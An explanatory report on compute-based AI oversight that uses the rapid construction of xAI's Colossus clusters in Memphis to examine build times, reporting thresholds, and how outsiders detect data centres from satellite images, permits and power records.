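# What the Months-Long Construction of Colossus Means for AI Oversight Based on Computing Power

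## Why do governments look at computing power to oversee AI?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Several governments have made it a basis for overseeing the most advanced systems, mainly by limiting where companies may sell AI chips and by placing duties on developers whose models take more than a set amount of compute to train. Much of this oversight rests on the assumption that anyone who wants to build a leading model needs an enormous facility, which is slow to build and hard to hide. In 2024 the company xAI (SpaceXAI since its merger with SpaceX) filled a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a reported 122 days and named the facility Colossus. Colossus was enormous but quick to build, which raises the question of how much compute-based oversight depends on construction being slow.

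### Training runs, clusters and their units

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Over days or months, chips pass large amounts of text, images or other data through the model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training a leading model on one chip would take far too long, so developers use a cluster, which is many AI chips networked to work on the same training run. The chips are usually at a single site because sending data between distant chips slows training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the size of AI facilities from satellite images and permits, counts neighbouring buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data centre whether or not a network joins them, so its figure for a site can exceed the computing power any single training run could use.

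Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step such as an addition. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of a chip or cluster is the number it performs per second, written FLOP/s.

NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for each H100 chip in the 16-bit number format common in training, but that figure assumes a shortcut most training does not use. The usual working value is half that, 989 trillion, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a cluster of 1,000 chips has a theoretical speed of about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Running at that speed for ten days (864,000 seconds), it would perform roughly 8.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Real runs are well below full speed because chips spend time waiting for memory and for one another. At 40% utilisation, meaning 40% of the theoretical speed, the total is about 3.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A cluster of 100 chips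 would take 100 days to reach the same total at the same utilisation, so a model trained on either cluster would have the same training compute, even though one cluster is ten times as fast.

Utilisation is also hard for outsiders to estimate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, but Epoch AI assumed 15–35% when estimating the cost of models from developers such as MiniMax and Z.ai. Someone who knew a cluster's size and the length of a run to the day could still be wrong about the total computation by a factor of two or three.

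Because companies use different chips, clusters are compared in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips in speed. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI adds up the chips' theoretical speed in 8-bit format, in which an H100 works about twice as fast as in 16-bit, and divides by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. In Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, for example, a million Google TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, both of which affect how well chips work together. In the notes to an earlier dataset, Epoch AI warned readers to treat it as a "sense" of size and not a precise measurement, so small differences between clusters probably mean little.

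### The case for compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the argument that much later work starts from. Its nineteen authors came from universities, research institutes and OpenAI. A summary for general readers, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), acknowledges that the OpenAI connection is a fair reason to suspect a bias towards developers.

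The case for overseeing AI through computing power, or compute, begins with its role in making models more capable. From about 2010, the compute used for notable models doubled roughly every six months, growing 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The performance available for the same money doubled only every two years or more, so developers got most of the growth by spending more and connecting more chips. They did this because it worked. Research on scaling laws found that a model's performance on its training task improves smoothly with compute, although its ability at any particular task can jump unpredictably. A regulator who knows which companies hold the most compute therefore knows roughly who could build the most capable models next.

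Governments can also act on compute more easily than on data and algorithms, which anyone with a copy can duplicate. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Large numbers of chips are harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable because clusters of tens of thousands of chips draw up to dozens of megawatts, occupy buildings the size of several football fields, and need large cooling and power equipment. Anyone building one must also obtain permits and an allocation of electricity. Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge that a determined builder could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that an observer who finds the building still does not know what its chips are computing.

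Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, a supplier can refuse to sell, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Compute is quantifiable too, since an inspector can count chips and look up their speed and networking bandwidth on a data sheet, while nobody can measure a research team's talent that way.

A concentrated supply chain makes this oversight practical on a large scale. In 2024 Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The supply chain has remained concentrated since then. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) add in *How to Catch a GPU* that three firms produce all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and they conclude that monitors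 could follow every new AI chip from the factory to its final site.

Several objections to overseeing AI through computing power apply however fast data centres are built. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given ability, so a fixed limit covers fewer dangerous models each year. Some specialised models also need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP, at most a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Monitoring can expose private or commercial information, and both governments and companies can abuse the power that comes with controlling compute. Heim and colleagues respond to the point about algorithms that, as long as more compute keeps bringing better models, the most capable ones will come from a few developers with a lot of compute. That seems right for the leading edge, but it doesn't address a dangerous model that was at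 the leading edge three years ago.

### Where slow building comes in

The usefulness of detectability depends on construction speed, although Sastry and colleagues did not present any of these properties as a claim about speed. A building that covers several football fields is as visible after a fast construction project as after a slow one, but faster construction changes how much time remains between when somebody first notices the site and when its chips are training a model. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) explicitly say that warning signs should be early as well as reliable, meaning that they should appear before the party breaking the rules has gained any meaningful advantage. Permits and power connections are useful signs largely because they tend to come well before the chips, but a developer who takes over an existing building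 can shorten that sequence.

Oversight through the chip supply chain depends on how slowly chips and the machines that make them are produced. ASML's machines took decades to develop, and in 2024 even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders of chips. Fast construction in Memphis shortens only the last step, from finished chips to a working cluster. A government that tracks chips from the factory would know about them before they reached the site.

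Fast construction weakens excludability and quantifiability less. Chips are as easy to count in a building built in four months as in one that took four years, though a register of who owns them goes out of date sooner if owners can fill new sites between counts. Withholding chips works best before delivery, so it is especially useful to have the rules in place before anyone orders.

### Notice, tracking and caps

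Sastry and colleagues sort policies by purpose: making AI development visible, steering who gets compute, and enforcing rules. For questions of timing, it is more useful to sort them by what they require. A rule can require developers or chip owners to notify the authorities about a training run or a cluster. It can have the authorities themselves track where chips are and who uses them, for instance through a chip register or by making cloud companies identify their customers. Or it can cap the compute that a company or country may hold or use without permission.

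Notice is the lightest of these, and governments need it because companies have overtaken them in AI supercomputing. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and a government knows what its own laboratories run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates that industry's share of the performance in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Officials in Washington typically heard of a new model when the public did, until a 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report planned training runs above a certain size.

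The weakness of notice requirements is that they rely on the developer's word. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules included no independent technical means of checking whether reported figures were accurate or whether developers had reported every relevant run.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared uses of compute from making sure that no undeclared ones exist. A duty to give notice can help only with the declared uses, and tracking is meant to find the rest. A cap requires notice or tracking, plus some power to stop people. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that can network with only a limited number of others, which would keep a buyer from assembling a large cluster, and training runs that cannot start until several parties approve. Export controls already work as a partial cap on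 what some countries can buy. Timing matters most for caps. A regulator can still learn something from a late notice, but a cap that nobody enforces until the training run is over has failed, because by then the model exists and its owner can copy it.

Any of these rules needs a trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and puts those above it under more scrutiny. A compute threshold can use either of the two units above. A run threshold applies to the total FLOP used to train a model. A cluster threshold applies to a cluster's speed in FLOP/s, whether or not anyone has trained anything on it.

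The choice of threshold affects who falls under a rule and when. In the earlier example, the 1,000-chip and 100-chip clusters trained models using the same amount of compute, so a run threshold would treat them alike, while a cluster threshold could cover only the larger one. A cluster threshold can apply as soon as the chips are working, whereas a developer crosses a run threshold only partway through training, unless the rule also covers planned runs, as the 2023 order did. However, a cluster threshold also covers facilities used only for inference, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests. Some would count that as an advantage, since *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime attaches duties to training compute and none to inference.

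### Colossus as a test

Colossus became a test of these ideas because the company that built it was so new. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI launches ‘Colossus’ AI training system with 100,000 Nvidia chips* (2024) dates xAI's launch to 2023 and its $6 billion funding round to May 2024. On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that the cluster was online and called it "the most powerful AI training system in the world", in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. He was probably right, at least about known sites. Epoch AI ranks Colossus first on that date with 100,000 H100-equivalents, ahead of a Google site with 80,000. Sastry and colleagues had published less than seven months earlier, and their example of a new AI supercomputer, at Amazon's cloud business, had 20,000 H100s. They had also observed that most major developers either belonged to a big cloud company or had a partnership with one, which made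 those companies the natural place to watch, but xAI set up its own site. The record did not stand for long. By Epoch AI's count, the compute at the largest site has doubled about every seven months since then.

The cluster's size alone does not show that oversight would have failed. Could few others build as quickly as xAI did in Memphis, or is that speed now normal? When could anyone outside xAI first have known that a frontier-scale cluster, one comparable with the largest of its day, was coming? How long would a large training run on it have taken, and who would have had to be told? Would a reporting threshold have applied to a company with no earlier cluster of that size, and would the report have arrived while a regulator could still act on it? If a site can go from an empty factory to the largest known cluster within months, can a country keep its count of compute up to date or enforce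 a cap?

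## How fast can a frontier-scale cluster be built?

Comparing xAI's four months in Memphis with build times at other sites requires using the same start and end points for each. Companies tend to count from the day serious construction begins. For oversight, the more useful build time runs from the first visible work on a site to when chips there can train a model. At one Amazon campus, this is more than twice the build time counted from the start of serious construction.

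### What the 122 days count

Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave the 122-day figure in a post on 2 September 2024, quoted in Hetzner (2024), *Elon Musk's just fired up Colossus*, but he didn't explain what counted as the start. Counting back from the post gives a start around 3 May. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to 24 April, when a new road appeared on the site, 131 days before the post. The end date is less certain. Epoch AI lists 25,000 H100-equivalents as working on 11 August and the full 100,000 on 2 September, the day of Musk's post, so the second date probably doesn't independently confirm his claim. Still, nothing in the record suggests that the true figure is far from four months.

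Nvidia says training began 19 days after the first rack (a cabinet of servers) arrived on the factory floor. Those 19 days cover only the first chips, not all 100,000, but they suggest that most of the four months went into preparing the building, its power and its cooling.

xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* adds three more numbers. Unnamed others told the company to expect 24 months. The second 100,000 chips took 92 days. The whole project, from groundbreaking in May 2024 to 200,000 chips in February 2025, took 276. These don't fit end to end, since 122 and 92 make only 214. Epoch AI dates the 200,000 to 17 February 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. The 92 days therefore probably run from the start of work on the expansion, around the middle of November. For somebody tracking how much compute the site held, it doubled in five and a half months and not in three.

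The chip count is also slightly uncertain. xAI advertises 200,000 H100s in a single cluster but gives 180,000 further down the same page. Epoch AI counts 150,000 H100s and 50,000 of the newer H200s, and notes that xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 chips in February 2025. So the largest run on the cluster may have used only three quarters of it.

### What was already in place

xAI installed Colossus in an existing building, a former Electrolux appliance factory, using standard racks with their own liquid cooling. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes the rack, rather than the room, as the unit of design. This lets a crew repeat one installation many times without having to redesign the hall whenever the chips get denser.

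Much of the money and some of the chips were already available too. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the first 100,000 chips at $5.3 billion, which the $6 billion from xAI's May funding round would have covered. As Hetzner reported, xAI also took chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. Because there were queues for large chip orders, taking Tesla's chips may have saved more time than anything done in Memphis.

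Talks about the site are harder to date. Hetzner wrote that xAI chose Memphis only in June. That can't be right if construction began in April or May, but June may be when the choice became public. Either way, xAI must have dealt with the factory's owner, and probably with the city and its utility, before the count began. Nobody has published how long that took.

The biggest omission is electricity. The local utility and its supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, approved 150 megawatts (MW) for the first phase. Data Center Frontier reported that some of this came through an existing substation and some needed a new one. Epoch AI estimates that the first 100,000 chips and their servers needed 139 MW at full load, excluding cooling. Adding cooling and other overheads at Epoch AI's usual rate gives about 195 MW, more than the utility had approved. xAI filled the gap with on-site gas generators,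 which led to a dispute over permits. It also agreed to let the utility cut its supply when the grid was under strain.

The permanent power and cooling systems took much longer. Epoch AI's satellite images show a second substation almost connected on 6 March 2025, after all 200,000 chips were running. In autumn 2025, while xAI was replacing temporary chillers with cooling towers, Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's working capacity from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000 for about two months. In February 2026, the third substation looked finished and the last of the old chillers were out of use. That was nearly 22 months after work began, not far from the 24 months xAI had heard at the start. This suggests that much of the time xAI saved came from running the chips before the permanent plant was ready, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the site by then held almost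 three times its original compute.

### Build times at other sites

To compare sites, Epoch AI uses three milestones: the first visible land clearing or construction, the first sign that a building is operating, and the date when the whole facility can draw one gigawatt (1,000 MW), somewhat more than San Diego's average demand. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, so some of these dates are estimates made by applying a rule of thumb to satellite images.

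The table gives the dates for six of the largest American sites. The final column shows Epoch AI's estimates at the end of November 2026. The gigawatt dates are calculated from IT power, using the overheads in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*: 20% for companies such as Amazon and Google, and 40% for most others.

| Site (chip owner) | First work on site | First chips working, in H100-equivalents | Time to first chips | Whole facility at 1 GW | Latest H100-equivalents |
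|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 24 Apr 2024 | 25,000 on 11 Aug 2024; 100,000 on 2 Sep | under 4 months; just over 4 for 100,000 | not planned | 276,000 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 28 Feb 2025 | 278,000 on 19 Oct 2025 | 8 months | by Jun 2026, after 16 months | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle) | 31 May 2024 | 127,000 on 26 Sep 2025 | 16 months | about Nov 2026, after 29 months | 1,019,000 |
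| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 9 Feb 2024 | 300,000 on 23 Jun 2025 | 16 months | Mar 2026, after 25 months | 818,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 9 Apr 2023 | 388,000 on 14 Oct 2025 | 30 months | not yet | 769,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 14 Apr 2022 | 87,000 on 14 Oct 2025 | 42 months | not yet | 770,000 |

xAI's second site shows that the first was no fluke. It also started with an existing building, a warehouse of a million square feet that the company bought in March 2025, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* shows no chips there in February 2025 and about 280,000 H100-equivalents in October. Measured in compute per day, this was faster than Colossus 1. Measured in hardware it was slower, since the new cluster consisted of roughly 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors, each worth about two and a half H100s. xAI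 installed about as many chips as before and took almost twice as long, though they needed far more power.

Companies that started on open land took about twice as long again. In Abilene, Texas, where Oracle is installing chips for OpenAI, the first building took 16 months. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives about the same construction time for the third and fourth buildings, so Oracle and its partners don't seem to have sped up with practice. Racks began arriving in June 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that filling the first building takes three months. A 200 MW substation dating from 2022 also gave this site a head start on power.

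Among these cases, the build time of Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, depends most on which start and end dates are used. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* shows land clearing from February 2024 and seven buildings operating in June 2025, about 16 months later. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction started in September 2024 and that seven buildings were running within seven months, which would be close to xAI's pace.

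The longest times in the table need careful interpretation. According to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, Microsoft's site near Atlanta took 30 months. Its first chips came online as a block of 388,000 H100-equivalents because the buildings work in pairs. Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, began as a conventional data centre in 2017, according to GlobeSt, and Meta turned it over to AI in early 2025. Prometheus is therefore partly another conversion, and its first chips came online well under a year after Meta decided to convert it.

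Meta also tried to speed up construction by housing chips in weatherproof tents. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, land clearing for one group of five tents started in June 2025, and all five had roofs by January 2026. In August they still had no power because the gas plant meant to supply them wasn't running. Epoch AI expected them to start operating at the end of November, about 18 months after clearing began and most of a year after the roofs were finished.

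In late 2025, Epoch AI (2025) reported that build times for gigawatt-scale data centres "can be 2 years or less". Of the three sites that have since reached about a gigawatt, only Colossus 2 did so in under two years, though New Carlisle came close at 25 months. A very fast builder can finish in two years, but that is not yet the norm. Forecasts have also slipped. When it launched its database, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to pass 1,360 MW of facility power by late 2026, but its current estimate works out at about 810 MW.

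### The seven-month doubling

Individual sites take a year or more to build, but the record for compute at a single site has risen very fast. In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted a line to the ten occasions since August 2024 when a site set a new record, and found that the record grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI also ran 1,000 simulations that shifted each site's size and date at random, to test how much errors could change this estimate. Most gave growth of between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year, or a doubling every five to ten months.

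Epoch AI has since cut its estimates for Prometheus so much that two of the records in the June analysis are no longer records. The trend still holds, because going from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to the 1,475,000 that Epoch AI now gives for Colossus 2 is a doubling roughly every seven months.

The seven-month doubling time reflects how much bigger each new project is than the last, along with improvements in the chips, rather than how long a record cluster takes to build. Work on the record-holding sites overlapped. Microsoft's began in 2023 and Amazon's in early 2024, and each held the record in late 2025. Better chips account for a considerable part of the trend. In an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Campos and Cottier found that the record for power at one site doubles only every ten months. A builder can therefore double a site's compute without doubling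 its electricity supply, which is usually the part that takes longest.

The record for cluster size should now stall for a while. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, after which two giant projects, in Iowa and Louisiana, would bring the record back to trend. That return to trend has looked less certain since late October, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lowered its figure for the Iowa site's planned size from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million.

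### Claimed and observed capacity

Musk's figure of 122 days is well supported, but some later claims about his sites went beyond what outsiders could confirm. In September 2025 Bisnow reported an estimate by SemiAnalysis, an industry data firm, that Colossus 2 had 200 MW "up and running" after six months, compared with about 15 months for rivals. Epoch AI looked at the site that month and found enough chillers for 200 MW, but the turbines meant to power it weren't fully connected. It counts no working chips there until October. SemiAnalysis itself warned that chips start working some time after the data centre does. Bisnow added that xAI hadn't yet raised the money to buy the chips Nvidia had set aside for it.

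The gap was wider in January 2026, when Musk announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April, according to Teslarati. A satellite image from Epoch AI showed cooling for only about 350 MW, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Estimates based on cooling equipment can be off by a factor of two in either direction, but even double this one, about 700 MW, is well below a gigawatt.

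SpaceX's filing for its stock-market listing fits the satellite evidence better than it fits Musk's post on X. The filing, which Epoch AI quotes, described a first cluster of about 210 MW and a second of 220 MW. Epoch AI matches the first to October 2025 and the second to April 2026. The filing is better evidence than the post because a company faces legal liability for false statements in such a document. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions, since companies differ over whether "operational" means that a site has power or that its chips are working. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility passed one gigawatt between April and June 2026, so Musk's claim was early by three to five months, which is a long time for a regulator, though not for a construction project.

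Outside estimates also change. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI put New Carlisle's power at 1,037 MW and Colossus 2's at 946 MW. By the end of the month, it put Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW and ranked it first. Epoch AI judges that its estimate of a site's IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to detect a threefold exaggeration, but not to determine which of two similar sites is larger.

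SpaceX first spoke of adding 10 GW in 2027 and has since raised this to about 13 GW. Writing for SemiAnalysis in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) think this is possible. By early November they had identified sites for more than 9 GW, with 3.6 GW under construction. They also report that one new hall in Memphis is going up in about five months, and they expect another, just over the border in Mississippi, to take about four.

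For comparison, all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks can draw a combined 20.4 GW, including cooling. Adding 13 GW in the year and a half that Knuhtsen and colleagues allow would take around 720 MW a month. In Epoch AI's record, Colossus 2 grew fastest in the ten weeks to mid-June 2026, when it added 456 MW of IT power, or nearly 300 MW a month with cooling. SpaceX would have to more than double that pace and hold it for eighteen months. This isn't absurd, since it would be working at several sites at once. But the shortest times that Knuhtsen and colleagues give are for construction, and the tents in Ohio show how long a finished hall can sit without power. They also count less power under Musk's control than the data-centre capacity that is planned.

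In September 2026, however, The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* reported that a new team of rocket engineers had taken over the data centres and was working very differently from the people who built Colossus. Epoch AI's figures don't yet settle the matter. Colossus 2 gained about 300 MW of IT power between mid-June and the end of November, which is a large increase, but the pace was much slower than in the spring.

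### Who could build this fast

For a converted building, the evidence supports a build time of about four months for 100,000 H100-equivalents and about eight for 280,000. Both cases come from one company, which was willing to run on temporary power and had already secured the money and chips. Another rich company could probably copy the method, and Meta has copied parts of it. A planner who wants the fastest credible case should use four months and state the cluster size with it, because nobody has yet built a cluster at today's frontier that quickly. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents was the largest known in 2024 but is about 7% of the size of the largest now.

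A new gigawatt campus takes longer. The fastest projects on open land took about 16 months to get their first building working and 25 to 29 months to reach a gigawatt. Colossus 2, which started with an existing warehouse, reached a gigawatt in about 16 months. Abilene and Prometheus show little sign so far that these times are falling, though it is reasonable to expect them to fall as more builders bring their own power.

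A builder without xAI's money can't reach the frontier, however fast it works. Colossus 2 had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by June 2026, or about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, xAI's $6 billion would buy around 190,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of the largest site. Smaller specialist builders also tend to be slower. Epoch AI's first entry for a CoreWeave site in Denton, Texas, shows no chips in December 2024. The site had 40,000 H100-equivalents after a year and 130,000 after 14 months. Lake Mariner, a site of the cloud company Fluidstack, had no chips in its first entry, from October 2024. It had 20,000 H100-equivalents a year later and reached 293,000 only at the end of October 2026. Epoch AI gives dates like these a margin of six months either way. Both builders had large customers behind them, so a newcomer without such backing would presumably take longer.

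Less efficient chips add to the delay. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, runs on the company's own processors. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents for 170 MW, which is about two and a half times as much electricity per unit of compute as Colossus 2. A builder who can't buy Nvidia's best chips must therefore install far more power and cooling equipment for the same compute, and even xAI couldn't finish that part of the work in 122 days.

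A developer with money but no site can get a cluster faster by renting than by building. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would take over all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, and Epoch AI assumes that it was using the site by 1 June. If so, Anthropic gained more than 220,000 chips in under four weeks, with no change to the building visible from above.

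## How soon can outsiders see a cluster being built?

A cluster can change hands without any change outside the building, but setting one up takes generators, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, which outsiders can look for or ask about. In Memphis, the first trace visible from above dates from 24 April 2024. The public heard about the site six weeks later, on 5 June, because the city's chamber of commerce called a press conference. Apart from a few days of local rumour, nothing suggests that outsiders had found it on their own.

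### The public signs of Colossus

The main signs appeared in this order, all in 2024.

| Date | Sign | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| March | CTC Property LLC, later the site's occupant, registers in Tennessee | Public register, with no visible link to xAI |
| 24 April | A new road appears at the factory | Satellite images |
| 25 May | News report of a plan for 100,000 chips, with no location | Musk's presentation to investors |
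| 5 June | Announcement that xAI is coming to Memphis, with no address | Chamber of commerce |
| 6 June | A local newspaper names the old Electrolux factory | Local reporting |
| June | Gas generators start to appear outside | Visible from the road and from above |
| 9 July | Presentation on a request for 150 MW | Local utility, at a city council committee |
| 22 July | Claim that training has begun | Musk's post |
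| 2 September | Claim that all 100,000 chips are online | Musk's post |

The deal dates from March, before the 122-day count began. Forbes' *Inside Elon Musk's Mad Dash To Build A Giant xAI Supercomputer* (2024) reports that Musk chose Memphis in about a week, that the parties negotiated under non-disclosure agreements, and that construction began almost immediately. A chamber official told local television station WREG that on 3 March xAI was hoping to be running by 1 June. *Former Electrolux facility to house one of the world's largest supercomputers* (Ritter and Kirk, 2025) also dates the lease to March. So xAI had a site and a target date several weeks before the new road appeared.

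The public first learned of the cluster from Gardizy's *Musk Plans xAI Supercomputer, Dubbed 'Gigafactory of Compute'*, a report on what Musk had told investors. It described a single machine with 100,000 H100s. Reuters' *Elon Musk plans xAI supercomputer, The Information reports* (2024) dates Gardizy's story to Saturday 25 May, and The Decoder noted that the location was still unclear. The story was right about the size, but the date it gave was far too late. Musk had said he wanted the machine running by the fall of 2025, perhaps to leave room for delays or because he was thinking of later phases. A regulator who took that date at face value would have expected to have more than a year, but the full 100,000 chips were 100 days away.

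The announcement on 5 June also made the project sound less advanced than it was. According to the Greater Memphis Chamber's *VELOCITY MEETS POTENCY* (2024), the computer "would be located" in a former factory, pending approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) and other bodies. Work had already been visible for six weeks. The chamber's chief executive refused to give the address, citing "global security concerns", according to Michigan Public's *How Memphis became a battleground over Elon Musk's xAI supercomputer* (2024).

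The address stayed secret for less than a day. The chamber had named the building's owner, Phoenix Investors, and at 6:17 the next morning Phillips (2024) reported in the Daily Memphian column *The Early Word* that the building was the old Electrolux plant. A day later, the Daily Memphian's *Other Musk companies could consider Memphis; supercomputer will use 100K Nvidia chips* (2024) linked the 100,000 chips to the Memphis site.

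Local reporters also corrected the date. In mid-June, the Daily Memphian's *The xAI gigafactory could be ready this summer or fall* cited a source who thought the cluster could start in August 2024. On 2 July, Surrett and Hardiman (2024) reported in *Memphis xAI to be complete in late July, early August* that construction was half finished. Subscribers to the Daily Memphian therefore knew the cluster's size, location and approximate start date about eleven weeks before the full cluster was running.

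### Signs that needed no help from xAI

Most of this information first came out because people chose to share it. Musk briefed his investors and posted on X, and the chamber of commerce wanted publicity for the city. If they had all kept quiet, outsiders would have had to rely on records and what they could see.

Outsiders would have learned little from company and property records. In July, Forbes could report only that CTC Property was probably linked to xAI. It was October before Surrett's *XAI approved to lease 552 acres in Southwest Memphis for expansion* described the company as an xAI affiliate. The deed didn't name xAI either, because xAI rented the factory. No Musk company owned the building until May 2026, when a SpaceX affiliate bought it for $185 million (CoStar News, 2026).

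Air-quality permits are usually one of the best sources of information on a data centre, but in the summer of 2024 xAI had none for its generators. The county health department told reporters that it regulated such generators only if they stayed in one place for more than 364 days. Anyone driving past could see the generators but had no particular reason to connect them with AI, because the factory stands in an industrial zone with a steel mill, an oil refinery and a power plant.

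Electricity was a much better sign. TVA's board has to approve any supply above 100 MW, which creates a public record, though xAI could take its first 50 MW without that vote. *xAi Project Quick Facts*, a fact sheet from the city utility MLGW, gave the site's location, the power and water it would use, and the new substation it would need, and stated that xAI was already operating there.

Four local groups assembled an accurate picture from such documents and the local press, without inside access. Their letter to TVA's board, *Memphis community opposition to TVA and MLGW request to provide 150 MW* (Memphis coalition, 2024), dates the fact sheet to 23 July. Using the utility's presentation and local press reports, the groups worked out that xAI wanted 150 MW by the end of the year, about 5% of the utility's daily load. They also cited a report that the cluster would start in mid-August. But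 the letter is dated 29 July, a week after Musk said that training had begun.

The utility had known for much longer. The chamber told WREG that the utility's ability to supply the power sealed the deal, which puts its involvement in the spring at the latest. But the officials who were briefed had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Michigan Public reports that city council members found out only on the day of the announcement or the night before. These agreements were the main reason the project stayed secret, since anyone could look at the building. When NPR later requested the utility's contracts with xAI, the request was refused on the ground that the requester wasn't a Tennessee citizen. A regulator with a legal right to hear about large power requests could probably have learned of Colossus before the first road appeared.

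Once people knew the address, a skilled outsider could estimate within a day or so how many chips the site could run. When Musk said on 22 July that the cluster was training, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis at first thought this impossible, since the grid was supplying only about 7 MW, enough for around 4,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk powers new 'World's Fastest AI Data Center'* recounts that he then counted 14 mobile generators of 2.5 MW each in satellite images. Together with 8 MW from the grid, they came to 43 MW, which he judged enough for about 32,000 chips if xAI limited their power a little. Epoch AI later put the cluster at 25,000 H100-equivalents on 11 August, fairly close to Patel's estimate. He couldn't tell when the other chips would start, because that depended on how quickly xAI could bring in more generators or finish its substation.

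### How Epoch AI finds and measures a site

Epoch AI does the same kind of work systematically and publishes its method. Its researchers usually start with text, collecting leads from company announcements, news stories, social media and other people's databases. The New York Times, for example, first alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. Knowing only the county, they looked through satellite images for freshly cleared land, found a large patch, and recognised the buildings on it because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. They find some sites by accident, as when they searched for part of Meta's Prometheus and found an Amazon site and a Microsoft site nearby.

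Next, analysts work out when construction happened. The European satellite Sentinel-2 provides free images with pixels ten metres across, and Epoch AI can get a low-resolution image of a site about every three days, weather permitting. These are enough to show when a builder clears land and adds a roof. Identifying equipment requires commercial images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less, which are available only occasionally.

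In the sharper images the researchers look for a combination of three things that a warehouse or ordinary factory rarely has:

- cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, around the building or on its roof
- backup generators, usually in a row along the building
- a substation, which connects the site to the grid.

Permits provide some details that the images don't show. An application for an air-quality permit lists the number and capacity of the generators, and often the number of buildings planned. This makes permits especially useful for predicting what will be built, although plans change.

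Cooling then gives an estimate of power, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Using the specifications of several hundred cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a model that predicts a unit's cooling capacity from the number and size of its fans and the space it takes up. The calculation is:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and the model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling water flow listed in the building's permit converts to about 212 MW.

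The last step is to estimate the number of chips. Epoch AI divides the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. Its figures for Colossus 1 imply about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, so a site with 100 MW of IT power could run roughly 72,000 of them. If the researchers don't know which chips a site has, they infer the type from what its owner was buying one quarter earlier. A wrong guess about the type can matter more than an error in the cooling estimate. For example, a site with Huawei's processors could have less than half the compute of a site with Nvidia's and the same cooling.

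### Accuracy and coverage

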